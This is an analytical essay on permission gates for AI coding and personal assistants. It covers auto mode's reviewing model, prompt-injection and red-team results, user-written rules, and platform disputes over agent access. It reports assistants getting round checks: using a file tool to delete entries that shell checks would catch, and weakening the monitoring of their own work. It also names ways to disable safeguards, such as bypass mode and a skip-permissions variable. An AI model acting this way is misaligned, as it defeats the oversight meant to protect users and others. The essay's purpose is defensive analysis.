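This is better evidence than the tester study in that people were doing their own work, but users were not assigned to a mode. They had to opt in to auto mode at the time, and those who did may have been more experienced or had safer projects. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If long auto mode sessions set off more false alarms, the harmful share of flagged sessions would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

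Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run a comparison on prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each, and a successful attack would have caused harm such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Assistant | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (newest models) | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The last column suggests that the zero Anthropic presents as a result for auto mode is mostly due to the Claude models themselves. They resisted nearly every attack without review, so the reviewing model had almost nothing to catch. Codex's review is better evidence that a second model helps, because it prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

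There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Ten runs of the same attack don't count as ten different attacks, and finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that both vendors build into theirs. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared. However, the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them harder for Claude to resist.

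Willison, who has long warned about this kind of attack, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Outside red-teaming has given mixed results. Crosley (2026) reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Apollo Research's attacks got past a strengthened auto mode about 7% of the time, while one by Johann Rehberger succeeded in 60–80% of a handful of runs.

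### Independent tests

Other researchers have tested auto mode on the cases where it should be weakest. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope. A typical one is "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The other tasks involve deleting branches, restarting services and clearing out stored files. In each, the right targets sit next to similar ones that belong to someone else or that the user didn't mention.

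The researchers ran the requests in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and judged 253 operations that changed something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe ones, or 81.0%. Many of these never reached the reviewing model, because they were edits to files inside the project. The model let through 70.3% of the unsafe operations it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

The unreviewed edits are a gap in the design. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often removed the entry from the file that listed them. This is the reverse of the shell loophole that Zhong and colleagues found, because here the software checks shell commands and the model uses a file tool instead. The test probably exaggerates the damage, since editing a list doesn't cancel a job in most projects, but it is realistic for companies that control their servers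 through files in a project folder.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because they set out to make authorised and unauthorised targets hard to tell apart. The judge was also another Claude model, though it agreed with a human on 44 of 50 operations. Their comparison with no review is more useful. Claude completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, so the review made very little difference on requests like these.

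*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different weakness. A programmer might type `make clean && make` to delete temporary files and rebuild a project. What the command deletes depends on instructions in another file, and in one of the paper's examples those instructions also delete the source code and its history. A model that reads only the command can't know which project's instructions it will run.

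An alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed environment with no network connection. It then gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In one case, a command to update a database also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewing model blocked the command.

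In a test of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, damage occurred in 71.6% without any review, 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% when Caper took over the approval step in Claude Code. On another 682 tasks, with a wider range of harms, the figures were 19.7%, 14.8% and 10.0%.

These tests used a GLM model as the assistant and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so they don't measure auto mode as Anthropic's customers use it. The researchers designed both Caper and the test it did best on. But auto mode and Caper used the same models, so the difference between their results should come mostly from what information the reviewing model had access to.

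Making the reviewing model stricter is a poor substitute for giving it a report of the command's effects. Each of the 102 tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command. When the reviewing model was given the whole conversation but no report, the damage rate fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the report, in the researchers' own setup, the damage rate was 7.8% and the model blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions.

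Caper adds about half a second to each command it allows, on top of the few seconds the review takes. It can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to cut off the network while it tests the command. A hostile program might also detect the test and act harmless until the test ends.

### Objections and replies

A reviewing model's mistakes are harder to predict than a fixed rule's, because they depend on how the model interprets a conversation. A fixed rule fails in the same way every time, so a user can learn what it misses. In AmPermBench, the reviewing model missed a larger share of the unsafe operations when the request named a single target than when it covered a wide range, although differences between the tasks explain part of that gap. A user would probably have expected the precise request to be safer.

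OpenAI acknowledges that Auto-review trades predictability for flexibility, and both companies recommend a sandbox as well. A sandbox can contain some harm, but it doesn't protect the shared branches, because the assistant needs access to the server to do its job.

A second complaint is that users can't see how these models decide. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial assistants in May and June 2026. When they chose the "Needs approval" setting in the Claude chatbot, Claude sometimes approved an operation itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling them. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so they couldn't turn this off without blocking the tool. Codex had a visible switch for its reviewing model, but the switch covered every tool in the session at once.

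OpenAI publishes the full policy that its reviewing model follows. Claude Code can print its rules and keeps a list of recently blocked operations, which the user can approve for another try. But Claude usually receives only the name of the rule that blocked it, such as "Data Exfiltration". Users can find wrongly blocked operations in the list, but a dangerous operation that the model wrongly allowed looks like any other finished step.

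People may also rely on the review too much. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Longer gaps between interruptions make it easier to hand over more work, though they don't increase risk by the same proportion. If the miss rates from the tester study (86.4% for people and 11% for the reviewing model) held in ordinary use, a user who let the assistant attempt eight times as many dangerous operations would suffer about as much harm as before.

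Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going without asking what the user meant. That saves time on most tasks. But if the user says "clean up old branches", it would be safer to ask which ones they mean than to have a second model guess.

Anthropic replies that users should still review important changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers do. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's work. Chad Kunsman, who manages cloud systems at the payroll company Gusto, also goes back to manual approval for live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode to never approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these examples, and all three people are professionals who know which of their operations could hurt somebody.

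Auto mode is now on for many people who never chose it. It began as a research preview for one business plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When it became the default in August 2026, large organisations still had to turn it on, but by November new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations set up to handle American medical records. The October change also covers most Claude apps. Someone who uses one of them to answer email may want the same limit on messages as Magnussen, but would first have to know that Claude might send a message without asking.

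## Which limits users may change

Users can turn off many of the checks described so far. In the earlier table of eight requests, a request that the assistant stop asking for approval had the worst scores, although the change itself doesn't affect any files or contact anyone. It scored worse than the operations it lets the assistant perform without approval because it combines all their risks.

The formula for approval prompts shows how small risks add up. Suppose an assistant carries out 400 operations in a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a $500 loss, and the prompts catch half of the harmful ones. Without the prompts, the expected loss is 50 cents per operation, or $200 over the month. The prompts would prevent half of that, so removing them adds $100 to the month's expected loss.

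Turning off all prompts also covers operations the user never considered. Someone who is tired of approving test runs may turn them all off, and a week later the assistant could delete a folder without asking. The change in settings would pass the first of Felt's five questions, whether the user can undo the action, because one click restores the prompts, but that click doesn't restore the folder.

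How much a setting lets the assistant do matters more than the fact that users can change it. A rule that lets the assistant run one test command in one project allows very little. It also matters how well users catch harmful operations when prompted. If they catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, removing the prompts in this example costs about $27 instead of $100.

### Three layers

The vendor fixes some limits, an administrator can lock others, and the user controls the rest. Claude Code has clear examples of each.

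On Windows, Claude Code never runs PowerShell's deletion command on the top level of a drive or on the user's home folder, in any mode. No one can change how many blocked actions it takes for auto mode to go back to asking the user, either. But few of Anthropic's limits are this firm. Auto mode's ban on sending out code or secrets is a hard denial, which no request in the conversation can lift. But users can replace the whole list of hard denials in a settings file, and the ban is dropped if the new list leaves out the built-in rules.

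Similarly, bypass mode skips almost all prompts but keeps the one for deleting the home folder. A user can turn off this last prompt by starting the program with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Most of these limits are therefore "fixed by the vendor" only in the sense that users can't remove them by asking the assistant, and someone who knows where the settings are still can.

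The vendor can also override a rule the user has already written. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that lets every shell command or every Python program run, because those commands would skip the reviewing model. It leaves the settings file unchanged, and the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one for a single test command, stay in force. Even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its writer didn't foresee, so Claude Code also has a stricter setting that suspends every shell rule.

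Administrators use managed settings to lock limits so that nothing an employee types can override them. A company can install these settings on each machine or deliver them from Anthropic's servers. A sample file in Anthropic's *Managed settings* stops Claude Code from reading certain files, disables bypass mode and makes the program ignore any permission rules that employees or projects have added.

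These locks have gaps. If a company delivers two sets of managed settings to one machine, Claude Code by default uses the higher-ranking set and ignores most of the other without a warning. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, doesn't fetch the settings a company enters in Anthropic's online console, even when the employee signs in with a work account, so the administrator also has to install them on the device. In auto mode, a company can write rules for the reviewing model, but an employee's own exception can override the softer ones. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic tells companies to use an ordinary blocking rule, which applies before the operation reaches the reviewing model.

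In 2025 tests of Windows, an administrator turned assistants on, and each user controlled the assistants' access to their personal folders. Under Microsoft's principles, administrators should have no special access to another user's assistant, so a parent who administers the computer would have no special access to a child's assistant.

Users can change all other settings. Anthropic gives the colour theme as an example of a personal setting and security policy as one of an organisation's. Users can also tighten their own limits, for instance by banning bypass mode in their settings so that they can't switch it on when in a hurry.

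### What the models' own rules leave open

All of these limits are in the software around the model. Vendors also publish rules for how the model should treat instructions from different people. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

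OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly forbid actions such as breaking the law or contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Some defaults, such as tone, can shift with the mood of a conversation. Others, such as objectivity, change only if someone explicitly asks, so that the change is visible to that person.

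OpenAI has few hard rules because it doesn't want to decide for everyone what is good for society. If it trained its models to obey only the instructions it approved of, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore reserves hard rules for limits it considers necessary for nearly everyone who uses the models.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI moved its guidance on side effects from the hard rules to the defaults that users can explicitly override. Under this guidance, the model should prefer reversible steps, keep its actions in proportion to the task and avoid bad surprises. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi regrets the demotion but mentions that, according to a Claude model, it makes no practical difference because users could already override the guidance under the old version.

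The change makes sense for a user who wants to clear out a test folder quickly and doesn't care what happens to it. It would be a poor choice if the model's caution were the only protection, since an instruction that only appears to come from the user might switch that caution off. The Spec covers only the model, so telling the model to worry less about side effects doesn't remove approval prompts, monitoring or sandboxes. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

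The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude has the same order of authority as the Spec. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses can adjust Claude's defaults within them, and users can adjust what the businesses leave open. Businesses get somewhat more latitude than users, partly because they agree to Anthropic's usage policies and take responsibility for their products. Under the constitution, Claude should examine requests to unlock a behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. thezvi contrasts the Spec's reliance on rules of action with the constitution's reliance on character and virtue. Character is harder to list in a table of permissions, so users may find it harder to predict what Claude will agree to.

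### How often users loosen limits

Programmers often loosen limits. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, though the growth will presumably slow.

Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had allowed any shell command and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python or JavaScript. A Python program can delete files, read passwords and contact websites. Some of the people who wrote the second kind of rule may have thought they were being careful, because a rule that names one tool looks narrower.

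Sixty-two percent of users had either tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This is a poor measure of how many people have given up on prompts, because clicking "don't ask again" for a test command only saves a rule for that command in that project, while bypass mode allows nearly everything.

The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a better measure. But a small number of heavy users could account for many of those sessions. Some users may also have been running Claude Code on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, where bypass mode does little harm. All of these users were working with a programming tool, and people who use an assistant for email might behave differently.

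### Yan's experiment with user-written rules

Yan's August 2026 study also shows how people without a software background use standing rules. It simulated a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and expenses. Seven of them overreached, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

In one design Yan tested, people decided on every action. In another, they set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. In a third, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the user. The times below include the time people spent choosing rules.

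| Design | People | Prompts per person | Time per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model decides which actions need approval | 44 | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between them and the people who decided every action was still statistically significant, but the difference between them and the group that had a model was not. That model sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, so its result shows how people answered prompts, not how well a model would block overreach by itself.

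The rules did little because participants rarely used them to decide in advance what the assistant could do. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81.4%) were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule is less cautious than it looks, because it only postpones the decision until the assistant is offering to do something that seems useful.

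Private information is the clearest case. The tasks required neither action in this category, reading bank transactions or reading private messages, so "never" would have blocked both without interfering with any task. Ten participants chose "never", 2 chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". When the assistant asked those 23 whether it could read private messages, 17 agreed. Among the people who decided every action, 12 of 34 agreed to the same request.

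Yan can't explain why people with rules were more willing to approve. Someone who has just told an assistant to ask first may take each prompt as a sign that it is behaving well. People also changed their minds. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" to an action that later reached them as a prompt, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

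The simulation didn't put anyone's real money or messages at risk, and the four categories were broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked not only the lounge pass but also the airport ride, which the user had requested. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. The original sample showed a larger gap, 25.0 percentage points, but it included only 16 people with rules.

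Participants felt about equally in control in all three designs, so a vendor can't tell from satisfaction surveys whether its permission settings protect anyone. Yan suggests showing people examples of what they will be asked to approve before they choose an "ask" rule. After several similar approvals, the software could also propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about new recipients. This is safer than the always-allow button, as long as the user reads the proposal.

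### Permissions that users can't take back

A user who regrets loosening a limit needs a way to restore it. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let users set an assistant's permissions. Only six clearly allow a user to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two learn rules from the user's decisions but provide no way to prevent or reverse this learning, so a rule learned from one hasty approval could apply permanently.

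The proposals have three other aims. Twelve try to reduce the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven define their rules precisely and formally. Twelve enforce the rules with ordinary software or the user's own decisions, so that the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. No proposal fully achieves all three aims, partly because they conflict. Rules in ordinary language are easy to write, but software can't enforce "don't share anything embarrassing" until something, usually a model, has interpreted it.

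The five commercial products that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 mostly let users change permissions over time, with two serious exceptions.

Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw that permission from the session within the app. A new session started without it, but the old one stayed in the app's history and still had access if reopened, contrary to what the approval prompt had implied. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end that access only by blocking the app through the operating system, where possible, or uninstalling it.

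ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on OpenAI's servers, had no permission settings for that browser. It could open Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT's ordinary mode required. But the ordinary mode asked about every action that needed permission and gave users no way to approve any in advance. Users who grew tired of the prompts could avoid them by switching to agent mode.

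Either product may have changed since. Both faults show why a designer should test revocation as Michael and Roesner did, by withdrawing a permission and then asking the assistant to use it.

### Should owners be able to remove any limit?

An owner can format a drive, smash a laptop or publish a bank password without asking a software company, so it seems odd for an assistant the owner pays for to refuse to do the same. The case for letting owners remove every limit assumes that the device is theirs, that the harm falls on them, and that they understand the risk.

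Ownership is a strong reason to let users change a limit when the operation stays on their own device. A person who wants to erase their drive shouldn't have to justify that to a vendor. Vendors partly accept this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and people reasonably expect to control their tools.

An assistant on a user's laptop can reach much that the user doesn't own, such as an employer's database or code branches shared with colleagues. The laptop itself may belong to the employer or be shared by a family. The model usually runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can claim property rights too. But that argument would justify any refusal, however silly, so a vendor that refuses still has to show what harm the refusal prevents.

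The claim that the harm falls on the owner is nearly true for someone who lives alone, keeps only personal files and gives the assistant no network connection. A refusal then protects nobody else, and the owner is the best judge of what the files are worth. Claude Code partly reflects this view. The first time users start a session with bypass mode enabled, they must accept responsibility for what happens without the checks, or the program closes.

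Owners can agree to risk their own files, but they can't accept risks on behalf of other people. Accepting responsibility establishes who is to blame without restoring a colleague's lost work. When Muse gave out Matt Robb's address, the visitor came to a building where other people lived.

The third claim, about understanding, is true of some users. A programmer who runs an assistant in a disposable virtual machine without internet access knows what it can destroy, and a prompt before each command adds nothing. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for such isolated environments. Removing the mode would slow these users down without making them safer.

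Many other users don't know what they have allowed. One Cursor user, for example, turned off delete protection and lost 90% of a project. Software can't easily tell an expert from someone who is merely annoyed by the limit, because both click the same button. Even an expert can't fully understand a permission that covers operations nobody has thought of yet, which is a good reason for loosened limits to expire.

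Even if all three claims are true, the software still has to verify that the request comes from the owner. The hackers who took over Instagram accounts posed as the owners, and an attacker can do the same inside a session by using a prompt injection.

A vendor can meet this objection without denying the owner anything by limiting where the change can be made. Claude Code ignores instructions to the reviewing model in a project's own settings files, because a stranger could publish a project with exceptions written into its settings. A project's allow rules take effect only after the user has seen them and marked the folder as trusted. Its blocking and asking rules apply immediately because, Anthropic explains, they "only restrict". A hostile project could still block useful commands, but the user would notice.

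Add-on programs, which Anthropic calls mods, can weaken this protection. On a computer without managed settings or a business login, a mod can approve an operation that the user's own rule would have blocked. Installing a mod to get a new feature can therefore also change what the assistant is allowed to do.

Owners thus have a good claim to remove limits that protect only their own files, if they do so in a place that neither strangers nor the assistant can write to. They have a much weaker claim to remove limits that protect other people. But many limits protect both. A shell command can delete an old draft or send the whole address book to a stranger, and turning off the prompt for shell commands lets the assistant do either without asking. If vendors set separate limits for local files and outside contact, they could give owners more freedom over their files without also loosening the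 limits on outside contact.

### Why an assistant shouldn't change its own limits

A permission check stops an operation only if the assistant can't turn the check off. Letting a trusted assistant adjust its own permissions could save the user a search through the settings, since the assistant can identify which prompts get in the way. But any mistake or successful prompt injection could then start by removing the check that would have caught it.

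When a check blocks a step, an assistant trying to finish its task may treat the check as another fault to fix, even if it has no hostile goal. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its assistants took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work.

Claude Code therefore protects its own settings more closely than ordinary project files. Allow rules in the settings can't approve a change to the folder that holds its configuration. In auto mode, such a change goes to the reviewing model even though most edits inside a project don't. The reviewing model's rules also block indirect methods:

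- sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window, as if the user had typed them
- starting another assistant with approval and isolation turned off
- altering the saved record of a session

The last rule protects the evidence a user would need to find out what went wrong. The variable that turns off the final deletion prompt has a similar safeguard. Claude Code reads it only when a person starts the program and ignores it in settings files. The variable has no effect in a second copy of Claude Code that the assistant starts from inside a session, but Anthropic warns against relying on this as a security boundary.

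Bypass mode removes much of this protection because it also lets the assistant change the protected files without asking. If a user skips the prompts for one afternoon, the assistant may change the rules for later sessions. Managed settings would still apply, but most home users don't have any. It would be safer to keep the configuration folder protected even in bypass mode.

An assistant can still help a user change the limits, as long as the user makes the decision. Claude Code has a command that scans the project and the commands from recent sessions, then drafts a list of places and services for the reviewing model to trust. The user sees the draft before it takes effect, but can only accept or discard the whole list, then edit single entries after accepting it. Claude Code may also offer to run the command after auto mode has blocked several operations, when the user is likely to be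 most impatient. Given how people answer other approval prompts, many will probably accept the whole list. A careless approval would do less harm if Claude Code asked about each new entry separately and showed which blocked operations that entry would have allowed.

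## What restriction costs and whom it favours

A gate that blocks too much also does harm, which is easy to overlook because an unfinished task leaves no damaged file. A company that sells its own assistant can also benefit from setting strict gates, if they keep competitors out.

### Waiting, giving up and switching off

The formula for approval prompts counted an interruption as about 16 seconds of the user's time. It left out the time the assistant spends waiting for an answer, which can be much longer. Kai Zhou, the engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck about an assistant that he started at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready for him in the morning. If it had stopped at 10:05 to ask about a test command, and Zhou had already gone to bed, it would have waited until morning for him to click once.

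An assistant can avoid some of the delay by skipping the blocked step and working on something else, unless everything else depends on that step. At Gusto, work that spanned several code projects used to stall until somebody approved access to the folders. At Garner Health, engineers kept lists of approved commands by hand, but the software still rejected commands they had chained together. Anthropic chose these customers, so their accounts show what kind of work gets held up but not how much.

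How much work a gate holds up also depends on the information it has. In the tests of Caper, the reviewing model blocked far fewer harmless tasks when it had a report of each command's effects.

Frustrated users may also turn protection off, as many Claude Code users have done. A strict gate can then prevent less harm than a mild one. Suppose a strict gate stops 90% of harmful operations but 40% of users turn it off, while a milder one stops 70% and only 5% turn it off. If all users face the same risks, the strict gate stops 54% of harmful operations and the mild one 66.5%. In this example, a vendor that tested each gate only while it was on would wrongly choose the strict one.

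Nuro had this problem before auto mode existed. Its engineers hated the prompts, but the company thought it was too dangerous to skip them. Zhou began building a replacement that approved routine operations, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack.

### The 25% figure

Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). It presents this as a sign that fewer interruptions increase output, which may well be true, but the figure doesn't show it.

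At the time, auto mode was off unless users or their administrators turned it on. Programmers who submit the most code see the most prompts, so they have the most to gain from turning them off. Suppose that before auto mode existed, heavy users submitted ten pull requests a week and light users eight. If only the heavy users switch to auto mode, its users will submit 25% more than everyone else even if the mode has no effect.

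Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the figure or whom it compared. If it compared the same people before and after they switched, better models or more practice could account for the rise. Pull requests are also an uneven measure of work, because programmers may split the same job into more of them. An assistant that runs overnight may also produce changes faster than colleagues can review them.

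Anthropic could have used the change of default in August 2026 to measure the effect properly, by switching a random half of the teams to auto mode and comparing them with the other half. Leaving out teams that switched back would bias the comparison again, because the teams that kept auto mode would be the ones it suited.

### When the user can't do the step

Several restrictions rest on the assumption that the user can do by hand whatever the assistant may not. Taking over the last step of a password change takes most people a few seconds. But somebody who can't use a keyboard or touchscreen, and who operates the device by talking to an assistant, may be unable to do it. They then have to wait for a relative or carer and tell that person the password, which the restriction was meant to keep private.

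For these users, a gate that requires confirmation is usually better than one that makes them do the step themselves, provided they can confirm in a way that works for them. Amazon's typed confirmation phrase would shut out someone who can't type. The operating system could instead accept a spoken phrase or a press on an adapted switch, as long as the confirmation comes directly from the user, because a prompt injection could fake one relayed by the assistant.

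Security measures can make this worse. Android has an accessibility interface that lets software read the screen and press buttons for people who can't. In a submission to the European Commission, Apple (2026) describes SharkBot, a malicious program that used the interface to intercept security codes and start fraudulent bank transfers. Apple also notes that Google has restricted accessibility features in response to such abuse. Each such restriction may also limit a legitimate assistant whose user has no other way to operate the phone.

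### Rival assistants on Android

A platform owner ranks the threats from other companies' software, and it may also sell an assistant that performs the same operations. Reading the screen, for example, can expose bank statements, which is a good reason to restrict it, but it is also how an assistant knows what the user is looking at. If only the owner's assistant can read the screen, it will seem smarter than its rivals even if its model is worse. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a security team that is too strict with a competitor doesn't reduce its own company's sales, so its mistakes are likely to go uncorrected.

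According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and many key functions on them are available almost exclusively to Google's assistant, Gemini. These include starting an assistant by voice and having it act in other apps. Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, estimates that Google and Apple together control over 99% of handsets in the EU, so people who dislike both companies' rules have almost no other phones to choose from.

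The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest technology platforms, requires Google to give competitors the same access to Android features as its own services, free of charge. The Commission argues that competition can only develop if rivals can offer an equally powerful assistant, which requires deep access to the operating system. On July 16, 2026, it adopted a binding decision covering 11 features. One is control of settings such as brightness, Bluetooth and "do not disturb", which would score close to zero on most of the five measures. Another is screen automation, in which the assistant opens apps in a separate window and taps through them, so it can order dinner but could presumably also empty a bank account.

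Google has to open the features in Android 18 by August 1, 2027, and has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Users will decide which assistants can use which features. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that this kind of proceeding only specifies how to comply with the law and can't end in a fine.

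Google replies in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already have safe access to Android because phone makers help to vet them. It argues that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without that check. The research on approval prompts lends this argument some support. If most people approve a clearly dangerous command, a consent screen won't reliably keep out a malicious app that poses as an assistant and has to fool the user only once.

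Apple made the security case at greater length in May 2026, in response to the Commission's draft. A phone normally isolates each app, so an attacker who takes over one can't reach the rest. An assistant that acts in other apps has to bypass that isolation. A prompt injection in an email could therefore lead to a bank transfer, and the bank's app might not be able to distinguish the assistant's taps from the user's.

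Apple has its own interest here, since it makes Siri and is subject to the same law. It argues that no model is immune to prompt injection. If so, Gemini is vulnerable too, and the argument doesn't justify trusting Gemini with access that other assistants are refused. A better reason for treating them differently is that Google can inspect and repair its own assistant, but may know little about an outside developer who asks for the same powers.

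Apple proposes that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would check each request before carrying it out. Every assistant would be subject to the same checks, and rivals could still compete on the quality of their models. But the platform owner's agent would have access to what people ask a competitor's assistant to do, and could refuse those requests.

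The final decision partly addresses the security objections. Google may restrict five sensitive features, including screen automation and control of settings, to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. It must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027 and final ones by May 1, and then assess each application within four weeks. Independent bodies, as well as Google, will certify assistants.

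Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that this gives Google back control over the features rivals need most. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. One possible condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but there is no measurable test of what is adequate. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission ruled that a platform owner may not restrict others merely because it doesn't trust them, since nobody outside the company can verify trust. The analysis suggests that the Commission may now see AI assistants as a different kind of risk from the connected devices in that case.

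Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. It also asked for a temporary suspension, but Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) notes that, according to public reports, this request concerns a separate decision on sharing search data. If those reports are right, the Android deadlines still apply while the court considers the appeal.

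### Services that turn assistants away

A website can refuse an assistant even if the user's phone or computer allows it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. It argued that Comet created security risks and might not pick the best price or delivery option. Perplexity said the lawsuit was about advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

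A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon in March 2026, though the order was on hold during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order in August. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking law it had relied on, because the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers and the assistant is the user's tool. The judges also called Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon.

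In its narrow ruling, the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does, and Amazon can still restrict assistants through its terms of service. On September 10 the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint and blocked Meta's Muse from its store (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On December 1 a judge dismissed part of the new complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

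Amazon's privacy worry has some basis, even though its evidence was thin. When Comet's assistant shops, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, and a screenshot of an account page could show a home address. A proposed class action filed in November alleges that Comet also sent Perplexity the full URL of every page users visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports that no court has ruled on the allegation.

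The dispute centred on whether Comet should tell websites when its assistant was active. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites, but Perplexity chose not to have Comet disclose this. A shop has good reasons to want the information. For example, it could ask the customer to confirm an order placed by an assistant, or look more closely at a sudden change of delivery address. But Amazon could also use the information to block the assistant altogether, so Perplexity had an obvious reason to withhold it. Assistants are more likely to identify themselves if the shop has to give a reason for turning them away.

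ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant met similar resistance in China in December 2025. It came on a ZTE phone and tapped through other companies' apps as a person would. After users had trouble logging in to WeChat, ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating that app. It then limited the assistant's use in banking and payment apps, and in schemes that reward people for using an app. The banking limit protects users' money, while the rewards limit mainly protects companies that pay for human attention, which is reasonable but isn't a matter of user safety.

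### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

A company can profit from a restriction that is also necessary, so looking for a hidden motive is less useful than examining the restriction itself.

Published criteria help if they are precise enough for a rival to know in advance whether it will pass. "Adequately hardened" is too vague for that. A platform owner could instead publish its testing method and the highest attack success rate it will accept, while keeping the attacks secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

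The best test is probably to apply the same rule to the owner's assistant, because that discourages excessive strictness. If the certifiers ran the same attacks on Gemini and published both results, Google couldn't set a standard that Gemini failed without restricting Gemini too. The wording of a rule can still favour the owner. A requirement that phone makers vet every assistant is far easier to meet for one that comes with the phone, even if it applies to all of them. The Commission has ruled out one version of this by barring Google from making access depend on being the phone's default assistant.

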